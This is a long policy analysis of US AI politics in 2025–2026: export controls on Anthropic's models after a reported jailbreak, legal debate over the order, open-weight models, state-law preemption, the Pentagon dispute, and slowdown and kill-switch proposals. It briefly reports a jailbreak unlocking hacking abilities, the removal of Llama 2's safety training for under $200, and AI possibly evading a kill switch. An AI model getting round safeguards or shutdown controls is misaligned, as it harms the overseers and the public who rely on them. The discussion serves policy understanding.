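OpenAI faced a milder restriction that month. At the government's request, it gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners before releasing it more widely. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system in which developers could show the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. In practice, the system is somewhat less voluntary. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that companies now knew the agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not use the system, according to S&P Global (2026).

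### The government's reason and Anthropic's reply

In his letter, Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, focused more on the jailbreak. He wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it and had prioritized keeping the product on sale over safety. An administration official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to officials' concerns. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details in the first call.

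Another possible reason for the export controls was that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports this, citing one person familiar with the matter. Anthropic says the White House never raised it in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

The two sides also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed routine defensive work, and that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its small, older Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. Anthropic had an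 obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter to the government.

Neither of the government's reasons fits the order closely. One was that anyone could use the jailbreak to attack computer systems, but the order left American criminals free to try it. The other was the threat from Chinese and Russian intelligence, which did not require cutting off Britain and Canada. A worldwide ban could still have made sense if officials expected spies to pose as customers from friendly countries, but Kessler did not offer this explanation when the House committee questioned him. He said only that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

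Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a model. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that officials should use such a power only under "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Congress would have to write the rules first, and developers would know what evidence could lead to a ban. In an essay a few days before the order, Amodei had similarly proposed that the government be able to block models that independent assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism.

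Favouritism was a concern because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that the dispute had influenced the order, but Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to stop working with Anthropic.

### Why lawyers called the order new

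The Commerce Department had often stopped sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China by sending a company a letter saying that it needed a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national anywhere in the world. Lutnick had used a regulation about military intelligence in particular countries to restrict people in every country. According to an export control expert cited by Reuters, the letter was also the department's first use of its power to impose interim controls on emerging technology.

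The harder legal question was what Anthropic had supposedly exported. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three answers:

- **The weights.** They fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the provider's servers, so a control on weights would affect mainly Anthropic's foreign employees and would not reach ordinary users.
- **Particular answers.** The law defines "technology" as information needed to develop or use other controlled items. An answer that helped someone build a hacking tool might count, but a recipe for soup would not.
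- **Any use of the model.** This was how Anthropic described the order. BIS had long treated online access to software as a service that export law did not cover.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the last answer is difficult to defend. The law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to their home country, but only if the technology has been "released". Fable 5 users see only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. The government could argue that a user might distil the model from enough answers. But the regulations don't count giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

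Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. He thought the order had at least a plausible legal basis, but doubted that this basis justified cutting off all foreign users. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel the order. The government withdrew the order a week later.

Two Democrats and two Republicans also questioned the procedure in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the Commerce Department had consulted other agencies and notified the public as the law required for emerging technologies, and whether officials had tested other developers' models by the same standard. Kessler later told the House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one.

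Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, thought the legal dispute hid a more important policy choice. The government could restrict only models that add substantially to what an adversary can already do, which is the marginal-risk test of 2024. Or it could restrict any model that has a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 depended on the marginal-risk test. Hoefer accepted that the stricter approach had a serious case behind it, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. He also expected officials to drift towards it, because they would only have to test one model instead of first finding out what every other model in the world can do.

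### Did any safety organisation defend the order?

ARI criticised the decision most clearly. MacKenzie's *Trump Admin Blocks Anthropic’s Latest AI Model* reports that the group's president, Brad Carson, said the decision failed the test of a consistent, rules-based process, but that the government "must have the capacity to evaluate and even block" advanced models in extraordinary situations. His position was close to Anthropic's. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that the process felt "very ad hoc".

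Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, raised a narrower concern in a post collected in *Tech World Reacts to Trump Controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos* (2026). He wrote that if the government had acted because another company claimed it could jailbreak Fable 5, AI companies might end up testing each other's models before the government allowed their release. Barnett was speaking for himself, and his remark is neither a defence of the order nor a clear objection to it.

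The Center for AI Safety came closest to defending the order. Its *AISN #75* pointed out that Anthropic itself had considered Mythos 5 too dangerous for public release. The center reasoned that if people could easily get around Fable 5's safeguards, the model could pose risks serious enough that the government might intervene if another technology posed them. This is a good argument for some government power over such models. But it depends on the jailbreak being easy and exposing dangerous abilities, which Anthropic denied, and it does not explain why the order covered only foreigners.

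Some individuals did welcome the order. In a discussion that philipreal started on the forum LessWrong, one person hoped the government would now "choke the AI industry to death" and dismissed the jailbreak as an excuse. Some effective altruists disagreed because the order slowed a developer they considered unusually careful, and because they expected political interference to make AI less safe.

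### How hawks reacted

China hawks had good reason to like the idea of controlling access to models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called targeted controls "prudent" but the rules for foreigners inside the United States "absurd". He was particularly annoyed that the Commerce Department was blocking an American company's models while allowing sales of powerful AI chips to China. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank, found the same combination "just baffling".

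Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, said the administration was right to treat AI hacking as a security issue but warned against harming American companies, allies and network defenders, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order* (2026).

Senator Jim Banks, who led the fight against chip sales to China, had written to officials that month about protecting model weights from theft by China and other adversaries. He also warned them that experts had "raised serious concerns about the difficulty of keeping such systems under human control" (quoted in Insurance Journal, *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley*, 2026). Banks had previously argued for chip controls mainly on military grounds, so this is one of the clearer cases of a hawk taking up a safety advocate's concern, though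 it doesn't show that he supported the order.

### How supporters of open models reacted

Supporters of open models took the order as proof that access to a closed model can disappear overnight. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long favoured decentralised AI, argued in *The Anthropic Fable Farce* (2026) that advanced AI can't be effectively locked down, and that only open and decentralised development would be safe in practice. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, compared the order to American export controls on encryption in the 1990s, when activists printed an encryption program's source code as a book because the law protected books as speech.

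Graylin and Rosenwasser thought the order would drive foreign customers to Chinese open-weight models. Within days, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any business could download and run it. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on an Alibaba model, and the Japanese company Sakana promised frontier abilities "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser call all three announcements responses to the order, but the order can only have affected their marketing or timing, because a large model takes longer than two days to train.

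Open-weight models had also started to approach the hacking abilities that worried the government. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* accepts that such an order can buy time, but argues that this does little for safety once similar models are available elsewhere. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, noted that China had recently announced programmes with abilities like Mythos's. But China's own claims are weak evidence, and in July the UK's AI Security Institute still found open-weight models several months behind.

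### Three positions on open-weight models

The order worked quickly because both models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have taken them back. This is the main reason some safety advocates want limits on open-weight models. A company can repair a closed model after someone finds a jailbreak, as Anthropic did with its new filter, but it can't repair copies of the weights on other people's computers. People who have those copies can also train the safeguards away. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

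Some China hawks wanted to restrict the release of model weights because China could use them. Their best example came in November 2024, when Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an old version of Meta's Llama model to process intelligence. Meta said that the model was outdated and that this use broke its terms, but it had no practical way to enforce those terms on the Chinese military once it had published the weights.

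Other hawks wanted strong American open-weight models so that the rest of the world would not build on Chinese ones. They argued, much as supporters of selling American chips abroad do, that whoever supplies the basic technology gains customers and influence. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in July 2024 that closing models would not keep them from China, because Chinese spies would probably steal them.

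DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 made this last position much more popular. When the best open-weight models were American, withholding them would have denied China something valuable. Once Chinese developers were publishing good models, China lost less if American developers stopped, and everyone else had a Chinese alternative. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the government to encourage open-weight models and described their geopolitical value. The following month, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models in more than five years.

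Chinese open-weight models have since gained many users. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that their share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many different models, rose from less than 2% in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. The two figures may not be fully comparable, because the second covers only the top models. Big companies also often buy directly from American developers rather than through OpenRouter. Singapore has built its national model on Alibaba's Qwen.

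Hawks who still wanted restrictions turned more attention to Chinese models and to distillation. Several supported bills to keep DeepSeek off government devices. Export controls can't keep Chinese models out of the United States, because they restrict what leaves the country. When the government withdrew the Anthropic order, Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a non-profit that works on AI and national security, told Reuters there was still "a question mark" over how it would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards in the American market.

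Safety advocates changed their position less, because weights are just as hard to recall when a Chinese company publishes them. Two months after R1's release, FLI asked the White House not to exempt open-source models from export controls. But DeepSeek did weaken the case for the US acting alone. If Chinese developers publish comparable models four to seven months after the best closed American ones, an American ban on open weights would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by roughly that long at most. That delay could still help people repair software before attackers get the same tools. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* argues instead that the government should encourage open-source tools for defence, because attackers will get capable models anyway.

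The law may even give companies a reason to publish model weights. Harvard Law Review points out that the export regulations exempt software that is already widely distributed. A company that fears another order like the one in June could try to avoid it by publishing its weights, which is what many safety advocates most want to prevent.

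## Where do AI safety advocates and China hawks disagree?

China hawks and AI safety advocates can support the same chip controls because these hold back Chinese developers and cost most American AI companies little. They disagree more when a policy would slow those companies or limit what the US government may do with AI. Three disputes in 2025 and 2026 involved such policies. Hawks in Congress split over whether states should be allowed to regulate AI. Republicans who worry about China mostly avoided taking sides when the Pentagon punished Anthropic for limiting military use of its models. When calls to slow AI development grew in 2026, leading Republicans answered that China would not slow down.

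A ban on selling Blackwell chips to China shows how the aims differ. If China offered to stop building more powerful AI and let inspectors check, a safety advocate might support lifting the ban in return. Senator Jim Banks would have much less reason to, since the Chinese military could still use the chips to run the models it already had.

### Four questions behind the disputes

| Question | China hawks tend to think | AI safety advocates tend to think |
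|---|---|---|
| How soon will very powerful AI come? | It matters less, because China can already use AI for weapons and surveillance | Often within a few years, so rules can't wait |
| Is China racing towards it? | Yes, or it soon will be | They are divided, and several think not yet |
| Can anyone verify an agreement to slow down? | Probably not, and China would cheat | Some think so, mainly by counting chips |
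| Is American control of such AI a danger in itself? | Much less than Chinese control | Yes, if nobody can control the AI or if those in charge abuse it |

The first three questions are about facts, and the last is partly about values. Many people, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, don't fit the table. Expecting powerful AI soon can make someone more hawkish or more cautious, depending on how they answer the other questions.

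### State AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Under Ted Cruz's Senate version, states that wanted money from a $42 billion broadband fund would have had to "pause" enforcement, according to the business news site PYMNTS. White House officials David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported the ban, and it was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

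Supporters of the ban argued that different rules in each state would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up. Cruz wanted Congress to put beating China ahead of AI safety rules. At a conference that September, he argued that whichever country won the race, "the values of that nation will dominate AI", quoted in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*. At the same event, Navrina Singh, who runs the AI governance company Credo AI, argued that the United States would lose ground if businesses and consumers didn't trust its AI. Axios concluded that the race with China had become an argument people could use for almost any position.

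Josh Hawley, who had proposed cutting most AI ties with China, opposed the ban. He, Marsha Blackburn and Rand Paul signed a letter asking the Senate's Republican leader to drop it. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Hawley also promised on Steve Bannon's podcast to get it removed. If all 47 Democrats voted for removal, they would still need four Republicans for a majority, one more than had signed the letter. Banks, the leading Senate opponent of chip sales, told reporters that he was "torn".

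Blackburn then negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on children's safety and artists' likenesses. When the compromise failed, she and the Democrat Maria Cantwell proposed removing the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so on 1 July. Particle.news' *Senate Votes 99-1 to Restore State Authority Over AI Regulation* names Thom Tillis as the only senator to vote no, so every China hawk in the Senate who voted sided with the safety advocates.

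That vote exaggerates how much the senators agreed. Cruz voted to remove his own proposal after blaming its failure on opponents including China and the governor of California, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. What senators did before and after is more informative:

| Senator | Before the vote | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley | Opposed the ban | Proposed compulsory federal safety tests |
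| Blackburn | Opposed it, negotiated a shorter one, then withdrew | Wrote a bill that would override state AI laws |
| Banks | Undecided | Passed on experts' warnings about losing control of AI |
| Cruz | Wrote the Senate version | Proposed relaxing federal rules for AI companies that applied |

The House vote is even less informative, because members were voting on a whole tax bill and the AI ban was a small part of it. John Moolenaar and Brian Mast, two leading supporters of chip controls, voted for the bill, while the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi voted against it.

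Many opponents of the ban were not worried about an AI catastrophe. The Dispatch reports that 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and children's safety groups opposed it. Blackburn talked about protecting entertainers. In *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), an Associated Press story republished by Broadband Breakfast, a conservative said the whole movement wanted to beat China but "we have different prescriptions for doing so".

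Supporters of overriding state AI laws tried again in November 2025, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). When that push also failed in Congress, Trump signed an executive order in December that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The following May, Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one based on notices to the public, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the department and Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

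Blackburn had at least partly changed sides by then. In March 2026 she proposed a bill that combined protections for children and artists with limits on state AI laws. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes the bill as an attempt to overcome the earlier resistance. In June she led talks on a similar deal. Her office said it would override state laws only on subjects the federal package covered, according to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*. This suggests she had opposed the 2025 ban mainly because it gave children and artists nothing in return.

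Safety advocates faced a similar choice when Congress began to offer federal safety rules in exchange for overriding state ones:

- In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would override some state AI laws for three years. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".
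- Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on disclosing risks, outside audits and reporting incidents.
- In September Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws, reports Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

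A power to block unsafe models is close to what Anthropic and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked for in June. Safety advocates who trust federal officials to use it could reasonably give up state laws in return, but others might want to keep those laws as a backup because of how the administration has treated AI rules. Trahan's November rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would avoid this choice by setting a minimum standard that states could exceed. Lau and colleagues note that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

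This dispute depends partly on how soon very powerful AI will arrive. A ten-year ban passed in 2025 would have lasted until 2035, well past the date by which Dario Amodei and many other safety advocates expect such AI. But if powerful AI is only two years away, a six-month delay from regulation also matters more to hawks. It is more useful to ask how much delay a particular safety rule would cause.

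ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that the United States could regulate its companies without first getting China's agreement, because Chinese developers partly depend on American progress. It also argues that Chinese companies wouldn't necessarily get the revenue that American ones lost. Abiri adds that weak rules can damage national security, first by leaving cyberattacks and disinformation unchecked, then by making biological weapons easier to build, and eventually by encouraging companies to release AI they can't control. A hawk could accept these points and still object to badly written state laws, but they do weaken the case for having no rules at all.

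### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic sold its Claude models to the US military on the condition that they not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person's decision. Anthropic said these limits were narrow and had not affected any government mission, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label*. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted access and, after weeks of argument, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March 2026. Trump had also told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

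The government normally applies this label to companies from hostile countries, such as China's Huawei. According to Fortune (2026), federal law defines the risk as the possibility that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a system. The Council on Foreign Relations thought the Pentagon was most likely relying on a law that lets it exclude a supplier without warning from contracts for certain national security systems. The Pentagon had never publicly used that law against a company.

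The ban's scope was also unclear. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) reported that it could stop every company with a Pentagon contract from using Anthropic's models. Amodei said the notice covered only work done directly under such contracts, and Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on other projects.

Republicans focused on China said little about whether Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth was right. In NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry as the Pentagon Cracks Down*, Mast, who wrote the AI Overwatch Act, said he wanted American companies "from Nvidia to Anthropic" available for the competition with China and saw no advantage in losing any of them. Rob Wittman of the House Armed Services Committee said the United States must not fall behind. Senator Mike Rounds, who supports blocking state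 AI laws, declined to comment until he had been briefed. None of them defended Anthropic's limits or directly criticised Hegseth.

Hawks had reasons to support either side. Elected officials answer to voters for how the military fights, and a general may not want to depend on a company that can refuse a mission. The Chinese military is unlikely to let its suppliers set such conditions. But the Pentagon was cutting itself off from one of the best American AI developers. Three Georgetown University researchers, quoted by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, made this argument after reviewing thousands of Chinese military procurement documents. They found that the Chinese military was developing AI for uses including autonomous vehicles and cyber operations, and they wanted Washington to strengthen its partnerships with AI companies. Axios pointed out that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had not received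 the label that Anthropic had.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) condemned the designation. Its vice-president, Morgan Plummer, said the government had created these powers to keep out foreign adversaries, "not to punish American companies for building safeguards into their technology". He also warned that the decision could make the United States less competitive, an argument a China hawk could have made. Plummer and ARI's president, Brad Carson, joined former defence and intelligence officials in asking Congress to investigate.

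Anthropic wanted to supply the military while keeping some control over how it used the models, a position some safety advocates could have found too permissive. Semafor reported that the military had used Claude in recent operations in Venezuela and Iran, neither of which broke Anthropic's two rules. Someone who fears an AI arms race may object to much of this work, while someone who mainly fears Chinese power may welcome it.

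AI safety advocates and China hawks disagree mostly about whether American control of AI is itself dangerous. Hawks often condemn Beijing for spying on its own citizens, so they have a reason to care about limits on AI surveillance. But many trust American courts and elections to prevent the same abuses at home. Safety advocates are more likely to want restrictions before a government has AI that could watch everyone or replace soldiers who might refuse an order.

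The conflict did not change Anthropic's position on China. In May, while suing the government over the designation, it published its *2028* paper calling for tighter chip controls. Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn’t want the US to help China with AI* noted the contrast. The paper's timing is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's support for the controls did not depend on good relations with the administration, though the controls would still help it commercially.

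### Slowing down

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked for preparations to make a later slowdown in AI development possible, but not for an immediate one. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises this distinction and the choice of "pacing" over words like "pause" or "shutdown". He would have been more explicit about the danger of extinction, but thinks stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures.

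Safety advocates disagree about when AI development should slow or stop. Some want companies to slow down only if models reach certain dangerous abilities. Others, including researchers at MIRI, want an international halt now. Both groups can support preparing for a later agreement, which would need ways to measure progress and check compliance.

China hawks have less reason to oppose preparations than a pause, because preparations don't require American companies to give up their lead. But most public replies from politicians worried about China came after Amodei's September essay on slowing down and addressed a pause or moratorium. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress could not impose a moratorium because "China will overlap us", as quoted in *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). Instead, he wanted AI companies to meet with lawmakers and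 work out a balance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said developers should be accountable for what they built, but that staying ahead of China was important.

Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, said in October that "China's not going to stop" and that a worldwide pause would be difficult to enforce, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, agreed that slowing down was not an option. Even Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down.

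The evidence that China is not racing towards superintelligence only partly answers Guthrie's first argument, because a country can keep improving its AI without trying to win a race. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing", and they want the United States to improve safety both alone and through cooperation. But if American companies stopped for three years, ordinary Chinese progress might be enough to overtake them.

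Some of the pressure to race has come from Washington. Rendall and colleagues point out that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. They worry that a country falling behind in such a race might let computers decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a system called "dead hand" to automate part of that decision.

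Guthrie's argument about enforcement concerns verification, which an American lead could make easier. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead when both countries agree to stop, and China secretly continues at its normal speed. If inspectors discover this after four months and American companies restart immediately, they are still three months ahead. If inspectors need ten months, China is three months ahead. The hawks' doubts are therefore strongest when the lead is short or inspections are slow. A secret project would probably also have fewer chips than an open one, which would give inspectors more time.

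China's government could have the same worry about American cheating. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who says that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". His remark is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept in a negotiation, but American hawks expect almost exactly the same behavior from China, and inspectors would have to satisfy both sides.

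Politicians who reject a slowdown may still accept other safety measures. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act in the summer of 2026. The bill would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down certain AI systems, to report incidents, and to keep records for investigators. The government could match its response to the severity of the incident. Guthrie said developers should have a kill switch, and the Future of Life Institute had asked the White House for mandatory off-switches in 2025.

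Lieu stressed that the act would not prevent companies from developing AI. That makes it acceptable to people who want America to stay ahead, but less useful to anyone who thinks the danger comes from building such systems at all. An emergency switch also works only if people notice the problem in time and the AI can't get around it.

### Conviction or convenience?

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both fear losing control of AI and want the United States to stay ahead of China. Among politicians, Hawley is probably the clearest example, since he has tried to restrict both American developers and AI trade with China. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill in September 2026.

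Other Republicans are trying to combine the two aims. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee, wants protection for children, workers and national security "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race". In November Moran and two Democrats launched a House caucus on AI safety and innovation. More than two dozen members have joined, according to Lau and colleagues, and the caucus wants to reduce AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. Because the caucus is so new, it is unclear which aim its members would choose if the two conflicted.

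Carson, from the other side, argued for chip controls on military grounds but later opposed the Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic. These positions are consistent if he wants a strong American AI industry that the government regulates but doesn't bully.

For most of the people involved, the alliance appears to be one of convenience. Hawks and safety advocates both sincerely want to restrict China's access to chips, but that agreement has only partly extended to other subjects. Blackburn opposed the ban on state AI laws and then wrote a bill with a similar purpose. Mast fought the administration over chip sales but stayed out of its fight over Anthropic's safeguards. Johnson moved towards chip limits within two months of rejecting a moratorium on AI development.

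People would show conviction more clearly by supporting the other group's aims even when that hindered their own. A hawk could vote to let the government block a dangerous American model even though a Chinese competitor might benefit, and a safety advocate could keep supporting chip controls after China had accepted a verified halt. Trahan's rewritten bill may test House hawks in 2027 because it would require audits when companies use AI to build more powerful AI.
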